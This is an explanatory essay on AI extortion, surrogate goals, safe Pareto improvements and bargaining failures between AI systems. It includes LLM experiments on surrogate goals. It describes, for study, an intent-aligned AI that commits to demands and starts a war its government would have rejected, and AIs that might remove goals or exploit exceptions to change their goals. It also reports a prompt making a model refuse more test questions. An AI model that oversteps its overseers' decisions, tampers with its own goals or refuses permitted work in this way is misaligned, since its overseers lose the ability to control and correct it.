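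By the end, Byrnes and St Jules mainly disagreed about how often technical safety research involves a real trade-off. Byrnes thought that most of it was helpful on some plausible views and harmless on the rest, while St Jules thought that trade-offs were much more common. Neither tried to estimate how often rivals would threaten a value-aligned AI or carry out their threats, although those estimates could determine whether the last step towards full alignment with human values is worth taking.

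### Staying away from fates worse than death

Earlier in the same discussion, Kokotajlo, who had written about commitment races, endorsed a design principle that deals with both reversed goals and threats. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the principle and defines "hyperexistential risk" as the risk of an AGI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The principle is to keep an AGI's design far from any design that could produce such an outcome, so that no small mistake could turn the first into the second.

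Suppose we could write down human values exactly, as a function V that scores every possible future. Flipping the sign of V would turn an AGI that tries to maximize it into one that tries to minimize it. V also identifies the worst possible future by our own standards. If the AGI that maximizes V is not immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is to bring about that future, and a threatener may end up doing so.

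One possible fix is for the designers to give the AGI a decoy, a second function W under which the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. If V's worst future scores −1,000, that piece of paper might score −1,000,000. An AGI with reversed goals would then fill the universe with such pieces of paper, and an extorter would threaten to write the number. Neither outcome would be worse for us than a universe full of paperclips.

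Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AGI would have a reason to remove the decoy. Nobody would write the number if the AGI did not hate it, so the AGI could prevent the disaster by building a successor without W. The successor would still have V, and extorters would go back to threatening people. Designers could instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, which would give the AGI a reason to keep caring about it. But then they would have to set how much the AGI cares about the event carefully, or it might neglect everything else to prevent it. Work on surrogate goals develops the decoy idea further.

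Yudkowsky would prefer an early AGI to be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs and avoids every side effect its operators have not approved, rather than a system with full human values. A Task AGI would avoid torturing people because torture is an unapproved side effect, without needing to know that torture is worse than death. Reversing its goals would not point it towards torture. An early system should therefore not aim to learn everything humans value, because a system that can work out all human values can also work out the worst future according to those values.

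An AGI that learned from human examples might still be acceptable if the people labelling those examples gave death and everything worse than death the same label. This would also weaken the incentive for cruelty, because a rival would get no more from the AGI by threatening to torment a million people than by threatening to kill them.

Fates worse than death deserve special care even though an AGI could kill everyone in many ways. Yudkowsky argues that designers cannot eliminate the danger of extinction, because anything powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its limits failed. They can only try to prevent that failure. Fates worse than death are a much narrower range of outcomes, which an AGI would have to single out. Designers can therefore keep an AGI far from them, and these outcomes are so bad that even a very small reduction in their probability is worthwhile.

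Two readers raised problems in the comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the essay. One pointed out that if such an AI had to choose between extinction and something worse, it would not care which happened, and that it would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other could not see how a machine could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since to find out that someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain.

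The second problem has become harder to avoid since 2017. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* observes that leading AI systems are language models trained to model human text and seem much more human than early writers on AI risk expected. A model trained on novels, war histories and sermons about hell has already learned a great deal about fates worse than death. To filter this out, developers would have to remove much of what people have written about ethics, law and medicine.

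A weaker version of Yudkowsky's advice, under which an AI may know about human values but not care about them, may still be useful. Extortion works only if the threat is something the AI would give up resources to prevent, and knowing about torture does not by itself give it a reason to do so. An AI with a perfect understanding of torture whose only goal was to keep a power grid running would be a poor target. The weaker version gives less protection against errors in the AI's goals, because an AI whose goal was accidentally reversed could still use what it knew. It also doesn't protect the grid's owners, who would still care if someone threatened their families.

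### People are targets whatever their AI wants

In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated three things that usually go together: who does the work, whose values direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, these are the guard, the parents, and the children. Carlsmith used the distinction to ask whether human values could survive if AI systems did all the work, but it also applies to threats. Replacing the guard with a machine that feels nothing for the children would not stop a kidnapper from threatening them, because the parents would still pay.

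As long as people control anything worth having, others can try to extort them by threatening minds they care about, whatever values their AI systems have. An intent-aligned AI does not create this vulnerability, and it may help its overseers defend against threats. The argument against value alignment is more convincing when the AI itself controls resources. If an indifferent AI had taken everything, a rival would gain nothing by threatening people, because they would have nothing to give and the AI would not make concessions to protect them. However, people in that position would probably not survive for long.

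A value-aligned AI might care about far more minds than its makers do, and it might control far more resources than any government. Both would make it a more attractive target for threats than people are. But an AI would not have to value every mind equally to share human values, because most humans don't. How attractive a target it would be depends on which human values it had.

### No rival, no threatener

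Extortion requires someone able to carry out the threat. A value-aligned AI that dominated the world would face little risk of extortion, because it could stop almost anyone who tried to take hostages. The concern that caring about human values makes an AI a target therefore matters mainly in a world with several powers, or one in which a new rival could appear. Having several powers might save people from a single hostile AI, but it would also leave a friendly AI with rivals that could threaten it.

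When an AI has rivals, the risk of threats depends heavily on what those rivals want. Another participant in the 2021 discussion thought it very dangerous to create an AGI with arbitrary goals and arbitrary ways of dealing with other agents, partly because its goals might be much harder to satisfy than a human's. Threats of suffering might not work on such an AI, but it might still be willing to make them. Alignment work may therefore reduce the number of AIs that would make threats, even though it may also create AIs that could be targeted.

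A simple model combines the two effects. Suppose each AI has the same independent chance of being value-aligned. Suppose also that value-aligned systems never threaten to cause suffering, and that all other systems would make such threats if they stood to gain. These threats are then possible only if at least one AI of each kind exists.

| Chance that each AI is value-aligned | Chance of having both kinds among 2 systems | Chance of having both kinds among 10 systems |
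|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 18% | 65% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |

The chance of having both a target and a threatener is greatest when alignment succeeds about half the time. Improving the success rate from 1% to 10% would make these threats more likely, while going from 90% to 99% would make them much less likely. The top and bottom rows have the same figures, but we will probably survive if almost every AI cares about people and probably won't if almost none do.

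The model is crude. Developers who use similar methods will probably succeed or fail together, which would make mixtures less common than the table suggests. The model also groups AI systems that obey cruel or reckless people with AI systems that have strange goals of their own, since either could make threats. Still, it shows why the effect of alignment on threats depends on what everyone else is building as well as on whether one project succeeds.

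### Could a value-aligned AI protect itself?

A capable AI might adopt a policy of refusing threats, which would give rivals that knew about it less reason to make them. Yudkowsky's warning about extortion applies only if we are not certain that the AGI is immune to it. But an AI indifferent to human values could adopt the same policy with less risk of harm, because a rival that was not deterred would destroy something like paperclips instead of making hostages suffer, as it would to carry out a threat against a value-aligned AI.

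Human values could also make it harder for an AI to keep to a policy of refusing threats. People often pay ransoms even when they know that paying encourages kidnappers, because they can't bear to abandon the hostage. An AI that learned its values from us might learn to do the same. If developers trained this tendency out, the AI could watch hostages suffer without giving in, and the developers would want to be very sure that it still cared about them.

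But a value-aligned AI would also have a strong reason to prevent threats from arising. It could protect likely hostages, try to stop rivals from acquiring the means to create large numbers of digital minds, and offer trades that made extortion less attractive. It would also want to prevent suffering unrelated to threats. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that a superintelligent AI could help prevent s-risks as well as cause them. An indifferent AI would not stop a sadist from tormenting digital minds unless it had some other reason to interfere.

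These benefits could easily outweigh the added exposure to threats, but nobody has measured either. The comparison depends on how much suffering there would be without a value-aligned AI. An AI that cares about victims could prevent a great deal of suffering if the alternative is a world full of careless or cruel powers, but there may be none to prevent if the alternative is a universe of paperclips.

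### Losing without a single executed threat

A party with good values might also do badly because it is unwilling to make threats, as Moorhouse and MacAskill warned in their essay for Forethought. Suppose a ruthless party uses threats to take 5% of what a scrupulous party owns every year, and the scrupulous party always gives in. The scrupulous party has about half of what it started with after 14 years, and about a tenth after 45. No threat has been carried out, so nobody has suffered from one, but most of the resources belong to the ruthless party, which will use them for other things.

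Carlsmith discusses the same weakness as a failure of the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their competitors do. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, could gather resources the same way as a paperclip maximiser and differ only at the end, in what it chose to make with them.

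Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might fail. The paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie and steal when the utilitarian is not. The best strategy for gaining power might involve suffering or tyranny, which would defeat the utilitarian's purpose. Protecting fragile biological humans could also be a weakness for the utilitarian. The paperclip maximiser can threaten to kill them, and the utilitarian gains nothing by making the same threat in return.

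However, the utilitarian could threaten to destroy the paperclips. Carrying out that threat would hurt nobody, so an objection to cruelty need not leave the utilitarian defenceless against a rival that is indifferent to people. A rule against all threats would forbid even this reply. Objecting to cruelty would be a greater disadvantage against a rival that cared about people, such as an AI loyal to a hostile government, because the most effective counter-threat might be against that country's citizens.

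A value-aligned AI would also find it hard to negotiate its way out of this disadvantage. Carlsmith distinguishes the disadvantage from an arms race that leaves everyone worse off. In such a race, all sides would prefer an agreement to spend less on weapons, even if they find it hard to reach one. A party growing rich from extortion has no similar reason to agree to stop. According to Carlsmith, the classic answer is to prevent or limit the kind of competition in which good values lose. For threats, that could mean laws against extortion, backed by enough power to restrain the strongest party. Scrupulous parties would have to help establish those laws before they lost too much to have any influence.

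### What this means for alignment work

None of this shows that we should prefer an indifferent AI. Suppose an indifferent AI would certainly kill everyone, and a value-aligned AI would keep people alive but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an s-risk through threats. Counting only these two harms, the indifferent AI would be better only if the s-risk were more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction. On some suffering-focused views, it is that bad. On other views, the value-aligned AI would usually be better, especially if we also count the good lives that people could go on to live.

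The target argument also gives little reason to oppose research that helps overseers understand an AI, correct its mistakes or switch it off. Such research does not require the AI to care about every mind in existence, and it leaves the decision about whether to give in to a threat with people who could already be targeted. DiGiovanni doubts that extra alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, but this does not imply that most of it increases them.

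The argument is stronger against giving an early AI both full human values and control over large resources. Before doing that, developers would need good evidence that the AI could deal with extortion and that a small error could not reverse its goals. They would also need to consider whether rivals could threaten it. Until then, an AI with limited tasks and human overseers would probably be a less attractive target, although it would be more useful to overseers who wanted to threaten others.

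Waiting would not permanently remove the problem. People who control an intent-aligned AI may eventually ask it to look after the welfare of everyone, including digital minds, and to manage most of the world's resources for that purpose. Extorters would then have almost as much reason to threaten it as if it had cared about everyone's welfare from the start.

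## Surrogate goals and other ways to make failed bargaining less harmful

Most threateners only need an outcome that the target wants to prevent, so developers might make an AI also care about preventing something that would cause no suffering if it happened. Researchers call this added concern a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and the name to a 2017 blog post by Baumann. Yudkowsky's decoy, the piece of paper with a meaningless number on it, was a similar idea that he reached independently.

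### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business if he stays. With a surrogate goal, the dispute would go like this:

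1. Before any threat arrives, Bob makes his agent care about Alice burning $100 of her own money. The agent wants to prevent this exactly as much as it wants to prevent $100 of hostile advertising.
2. Alice learns about the change and has good reason to believe it.
3. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market.
4. The agent is as likely to give in as if she had threatened to buy the advertisements.
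5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she burns her money and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose Bob's departure would be worth $300 to Alice and cost Bob $400, the advertisements would cost him $1,000 in lost business, and his agent gives in to 60% of such threats.

| | Alice threatens to buy advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent gives in (60%)** | Alice gains 300, Bob loses 400 | Alice gains 300, Bob loses 400 |
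| **The agent refuses (40%)** | Alice loses 100, Bob loses 1,000 | Alice loses 100, Bob loses nothing |
| **On average** | Alice gains 140, Bob loses 640 | Alice gains 140, Bob loses 240 |

Alice does equally well either way, because she is just as likely to get what she wants and faces the same consequences if she fails. Bob has to leave the market just as often. Baumann says in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a surrogate goal makes executed threats harmless but does not stop extorters from gaining resources and power.

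The agent has to care equally about both outcomes. If it gave in to only 20% of threats to burn money, Alice would lose $20 on average by making one, and she would go back to threatening advertisements. If it gave in to 90% of them, she would gain $260 on average instead of $140, and other people might start threatening Bob too. Even if the agent cares exactly equally about both, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising, but this would change how it treats a threatener who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

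A policy of refusing all threats would protect more of Bob's property if it worked, but it would also leave Alice worse off. Baumann worries that threateners would punish targets for adopting such a policy by harming what the targets really care about. A surrogate goal gives threateners no reason to punish the target because it doesn't make them worse off. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying anything that threateners would dislike, so that any punishment would also be directed at the surrogate goal and do no harm.

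### Choosing something harmless to care about

Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres practically never occur, so an AI with this goal would rarely waste effort on it. Preventing people from burning money would be a less convenient surrogate goal, because people sometimes burn money for their own reasons. An AI could also be indifferent to the spheres unless somebody made one to carry out a threat. It would then need to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

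The surrogate must also be separate from what the AI originally cared about. If the added goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals are separate, a threatener might combine threats against both to apply more pressure. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate that can get worse without limit, such as a sphere that the AI hates more the larger it is. The threatener could then raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat to kill.

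Threats against the surrogate should also stay about as attractive as threats against the original goal. Extorters might threaten to make platinum spheres more often than they threaten to kill, since only the death threats are illegal. Better mining technology could also make the spheres cheaper. Threats to burn money are better in this respect, because burning $100 always costs the threatener as much as spending $100 on advertisements.

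Surrogate goals get more complicated when several targets care about the same thing. A threat to kill one person puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopted a different surrogate goal, an extorter would have to threaten them separately, and might prefer the original threat. Several AI systems that all cared about human welfare would face the same problem, because one threat against people could put pressure on all of them. Baumann suggests that targets could coordinate so that their surrogate goals overlap where their original concerns do, but doesn't know how they would agree on this.

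Yudkowsky objects that an AI would want to remove its surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its new goals, and grants that this may not be a satisfactory solution but does not think the problem is insurmountable. An AI that follows updateless decision theory might not need to change its goals at all, because it would take threats against the surrogate seriously if that was the best policy from the start.

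### Why threateners might ignore the surrogate

If Alice thinks the surrogate goal of Bob's agent is a trick, she will threaten advertisements as before, and Bob will be no better off than without it. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people usually judge what others care about by watching what they do. Alice can see the agent working every day to protect Bob's business, but if the surrogate goal is well designed, she will never see the agent spend anything on it. The agent could waste some of Bob's money to prove that it cares about the goal, but that defeats part of the purpose.

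Letting others inspect the AI's goals directly may be easier. An AI that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing a surrogate goal before adopting it.

A fuller version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that a threatener may judge its target by the population the target belongs to. For example, a person who sincerely dreaded a tap on the chest would still be threatened with a punch in the face, because nearly everyone else minds only the punch. Similarly, an extorter that dealt with thousands of AI systems might threaten whatever most of them cared about. A surrogate goal may therefore do little to protect the first AI that adopts one, unless threateners study each target individually.

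Private information causes trouble even if Alice believes everything Bob tells her. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener who knows better than the target how much each threat would cost to carry out, for instance in damage to its reputation. Suppose an advertising firm owes Alice a favour, so a $100 campaign costs her only $80. She will threaten the campaign rather than the surrogate, since it costs her less if the threat fails. Bob could prevent this by having his agent treat burning $75 as equal to the campaign, but that would make threatening him cheaper for everyone. Someone who would gain $300 from a successful threat would need only a 20% chance of success to make it worthwhile, compared with 25% before. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, points out that when both sides are simply unsure about each other, it is also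 hard to deflect threats without making them more or less attractive.

A vengeful threatener would be even harder to divert. If Alice valued Bob's losses at more than 10% of their size, she would want to run the advertisements whatever Bob did. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't protect against agents that want to cause suffering for its own sake, which may be among the most dangerous.

### A first test with language models

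Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. One version has the company threaten to spread damaging rumours, and another has it threaten to burn the amount of money that spreading them would cost. The researchers took 20 answers to each version and compared how often the model gave in. They tried four methods:

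- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, which means further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate conversations to check for a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version.
- **A variant of the three-step procedure** used a model with extra training in rewriting threats.

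The procedure uses separate conversations because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In the last step, the model sees only the ordinary threat. If the earlier steps work perfectly, its answers must match.

Fine-tuning reproduced the models' usual responses most closely, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning had more side effects than the three-step procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models hadn't started trying to save banknotes in general. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first and by more than 10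 when they did not. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more questions.

In preliminary tests, models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to these as frequently as to real threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training text, where a threat usually concerns something the target minds. An agent like this would be easy to exploit, since an extorter could threaten whatever was easiest for it to carry out. Other models tended never to give in. The researchers changed the prompts to discourage giving in to pointless threats and to make the models' answers more varied, so the prompts partly produced the behaviour the researchers set out to preserve.

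The models were old by the time the paper appeared. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dated from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better, but there seems to be no published test of surrogate goals on them. The larger limitation is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that a model can be made to respond in the right way, but not that a threatener would believe the model will do so and switch to burning money.

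Real disputes also allow more than two responses to a threat. Bob might respond to hostile advertisements by buying favourable ones, but it is unclear what his agent's equivalent response should be when Alice threatens to burn money instead.

### Changing the game without deciding who wins

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer call one game a safe Pareto improvement on another if everyone can be sure of doing at least as well in it, without predicting how either game will turn out.

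*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. The parties could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with the same odds as the war. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, a lottery would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from a war. A and B would not have to agree on a fair division.

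However, a less harmful substitute for war may make the parties more stubborn. If failure to agree led only to a lottery, A would have little reason to accept less than 60, and it might be just as stubborn with rivals who had not agreed to a lottery. To avoid this, the parties would have to keep bargaining as if failure still meant war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this could work in the game of Chicken. In its version, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. They could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, giving each an average of 3. But a driver who expects the other to swerve is counting on 5 and will refuse the coin toss. Each driver may expect the other to swerve, or pretend to.

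The second driver has a third option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0 whatever the first does. Without a payment, the second driver would never concede, because swerving always gives them more. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6, so both drivers can benefit if the first pays the second to concede.

Before playing, the drivers sign a contract. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they will reveal the papers at the same moment. The contract specifies what the drivers must do for each combination of words, and the words have no other effect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game.

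| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What the contract requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 | They draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | The second concedes and the first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | The second concedes and the first pays 5 |
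| Both write "swerve" | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | The second concedes and the first pays 4 |

Each original payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This raises every payoff except the 5 for daring while the other swerves, which stays the same.

The strategic structure is the same because every difference between payoffs has halved. If the other driver dares, swerving is better than daring by 10 in the original game and by 5 in the token game. If the other driver swerves, daring is better by 2 in the original and by 1 in the token game. So in both games, daring is worthwhile if the chance that the other driver will dare is below one in six. A driver who would have dared in the original game should still dare, and whatever the two drivers would have done, each is at least as well off in the token game.

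This is also why the contract does not simply eliminate the crash. If both drivers got more than 3 when both wrote "dare", daring would always be the better choice. That would be a different kind of game, and the drivers could no longer predict its outcome from how they would have played Chicken.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions that Oesterheld and Conitzer set out: players ignore options that are always worse for them, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both are reasonable for ideal agents, but a person or a language model might well take more chances when a crash means losing 2 instead of 9, even though the odds that justify daring are the same.

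The drivers must also keep their promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), focuses on commitments that outsiders can check afterwards, because courts can enforce those through ordinary contracts. No court could enforce such a contract against AI systems more powerful than the state that backs the court.

### Payments, burned money and outside bets

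Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper examines three additions to token games. The first is burning money, which can help even though it destroys value. To preserve a game's structure, a contract sometimes has to raise one player's payoff without raising the other's. Suppose an outcome gives the players 4 and 0, and the token game should give them 5 and 0. If the only suitable alternative gives them 5 and 5, the second player can promise to accept it and burn 5. In a two-player game where token games without burning offer no improvement, burning money can help only one of the players.

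Payments between players create an improvement far more often, including in some games without a spare option like conceding. In a version of Chicken where the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone, payments allow a token game that raises the first driver's other payoffs and leaves all of the second driver's unchanged.

Players can also replace the harmful outcome with a payment to an outsider. In ordinary Chicken without the option to concede, every outcome gives the drivers 6 in total except a crash, which gives them −18. Suppose they agree that if both write "dare", they will choose one of the safe outcomes and pay an outsider 24 between them. Each is then left with −9, as if they had crashed, so their incentives stay the same. Before playing, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. If each driver dares one time in six, the outsider can expect to collect once in 36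 games, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers split the sale price and never crash.

The sale must not influence how the drivers play the game. An outsider who could provoke them would profit by doing so, and the drivers could raise the price by promising in advance to be reckless. Such a sale would also be hard to arrange in a conflict between the most powerful AI systems, because they might have no outsider to sell to, and because a payment can replace a war only if the parties can turn what they would lose in the war into something they can hand over.

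Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player to see how often such improvements exist. They did not include outside bets in this test.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games in which both players could gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 8% | 8% |
| A token game | 9% | 8% |
| A token game with burned money | 11% | 8% |
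| A token game with payments | 46% | 13% |

Payments make improvements about five times as common, but in most of these games only one player can gain, while the other ends up no better or worse off. Even when both can gain, they may prefer different improvements. In those games, a player who accepted the other's favourite token game with payments got on average only about 9% of its maximum possible gain. So the players may have to bargain over which safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to adopt, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. Results from games with random payoffs are also weak evidence about real conflicts, where there may be more to gain because war is so bad for both sides.

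### Renegotiating after the demands clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied parties that form their own expectations about each other and act only in their own interest. In their example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the second, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This can happen because each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot, expecting the other to yield.

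Suppose each assistant is a program that can read the other, and each adds a fallback. Each assistant makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and both programs have the same fallback, they take it. If that fallback is the third slot, both users get 1 instead of 0. An assistant that meets a program without a fallback behaves as it would have without its own.

A party would refuse a fallback mainly for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that each party is certain the others won't treat it worse just for being willing to renegotiate. They prove that, under this assumption, each party expects to do at least as well with some program that renegotiates as with one that doesn't.

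The parties still have to choose the same fallback. In a more elaborate version, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose from the outcomes in both sets. What a program includes can depend on the other program, so it can accept a modest fallback from a stubborn opponent without settling for it when a better deal is available. Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party has reason to accept fallbacks that leave nobody worse off than in their least favourite efficient outcome. Roughly, this means each party gets at least what it would have got by giving in completely, which is 1 in the meeting example.

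In the dispute over territory, A demanded 68 and B demanded 48. Giving in would have left A with 52 and B with 32, while war left them with 50 and 30. The guarantee would make each side only 2 better off than war. If each side lost 50 in a war instead of 10, it would make each 42 better off. They could get the guaranteed amounts without fighting if A took 52, B took 32 and nobody used the remaining 16. They would do better by sharing the last 16, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they may fail to agree on how.

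With the same numbers, if A can rely on this fallback, it gets 52 whether it gives in to B's demand or stands firm, so it loses nothing by standing firm. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the existing program offers its fallback too freely and that opponents can exploit this. A program could offer the fallback only to opponents that did not bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works.

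### What would have to hold between powerful systems

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. They could both keep these demands but agree that if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using the device. Failed bargaining would still lead to a struggle for control of the world, but people might survive it.

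This works only if neither system raises its demands because failure has become less terrible. An AI might demand 60% if it expects a safe fallback, but only 50% if it knows its rival won't agree to one. If it expects a fallback and the rival refuses, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. Researchers have not settled exactly what restraint each side should require from the other.

Each system must also be able to check the other's restraint. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, this means verifying what the other program would have done in situations that never arise, which is much harder than checking what it did. A surrogate goal might make this simpler. If an AI truly cares about the surrogate and makes all the bargaining decisions itself, its rivals may only need to verify its goals. That would still be hard with neural networks, because even their developers cannot reliably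 read their goals.

The order of decisions may matter too. If Bob chose his demands after deciding to give his agent a surrogate goal but before doing so, he would have less reason to compromise, because a failed threat would no longer hurt him. An agent that already hated the burning of money would be more careful. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if AI systems adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. But developers racing one another may not think about bargaining until a crisis has begun.

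DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by people. All parties gain from these improvements, and a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage research on them. The worry is that less careful systems, or the people in charge of them, will rule out such improvements first. DiGiovanni reports that in early 2026 AI models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given plenty of background material. The Center plans to test whether models recommend irrevocable commitments without considering safer ones.

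Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, for fear that it would become misaligned. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even if its enemies were threatening to torment digital minds. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI might try to use it to change its goals for other reasons.

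## Is reducing conflict a goal both priorities can share?

In March 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that making powerful AI systems more cooperative is valuable for everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. People who most want to prevent suffering have reason to agree because conflict is among the most plausible causes of suffering on a vast scale. People who give suffering no special weight also have reason to agree, since a war between AI systems could kill everyone, make some other disaster more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation achieves far less than it could have.

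Anything that helps two AI systems reach a deal prevents both the war and the carried-out threats that could follow failed bargaining, so people with either priority can agree that it is good. But they may disagree about how important it is. The Center itself said that preventing catastrophic conflict is more clearly important to people who put suffering first.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an indifferent AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while failed bargaining has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 0.1% chance of causing an s-risk. One team could reduce the first risk by a tenth. Another team of the same size could halve both risks from failed bargaining, because so few people have worked on them.

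| | Alignment team | Conflict team |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in extinction risk (percentage points) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in s-risk (percentage points) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total benefit if the two outcomes are equally bad | 1 | 0.55 |
| Total benefit if an s-risk is 100 times as bad | 1 | 5.5 |

Both teams do good on either view, but the conflict team does more good only if an s-risk is over ten times as bad as extinction. The example leaves out any effect of alignment on s-risks, though alignment could raise or lower them.

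### When conflict work adds something to alignment work

Conflict work is worth doing only if it achieves something that would not happen anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* introduces the 2022 series in which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni listed the causes of conflict. It sets out two conditions, and each can hold in either of two ways:

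- **AGIs do not always avoid conflict by themselves.** Some may not consider it costly, or they may become able to fight a ruinous war before they are able to avoid one.
- **Alignment does not make conflict work redundant.** Intent-aligned AI systems might still start conflicts that their overseers would reject, or conflict work might help even if alignment fails.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. If this is true, the first condition probably fails. But even capable bargainers can fail to reach agreement because of secrets, promises they can't trust or incompatible commitments. The Center adds that even highly intelligent agents may have too little evidence to form accurate beliefs about one another, especially when each has reasons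 to hide what it is like. A spiteful AGI might also be able to make peace but not want to.

The second condition is more controversial. Clifton and co-authors consider only conflict that results from decisions none of the AI systems' human overseers would endorse after proper reflection. This excludes the case of a dictator who orders an AI to start an unjust war, because making the AI better at bargaining would not change what the dictator wants. They admit that their definition is vague, since it is unclear what counts as proper reflection.

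Suppose a government tells its AI to keep control of a disputed region. The AI commits to accepting no less than 68% of the region, while a rival has committed to getting at least 48%, and they go to war. The government would have settled for 52%, but the AI never asked. The AI was intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what the government wanted, but it started a war that the government would have rejected.

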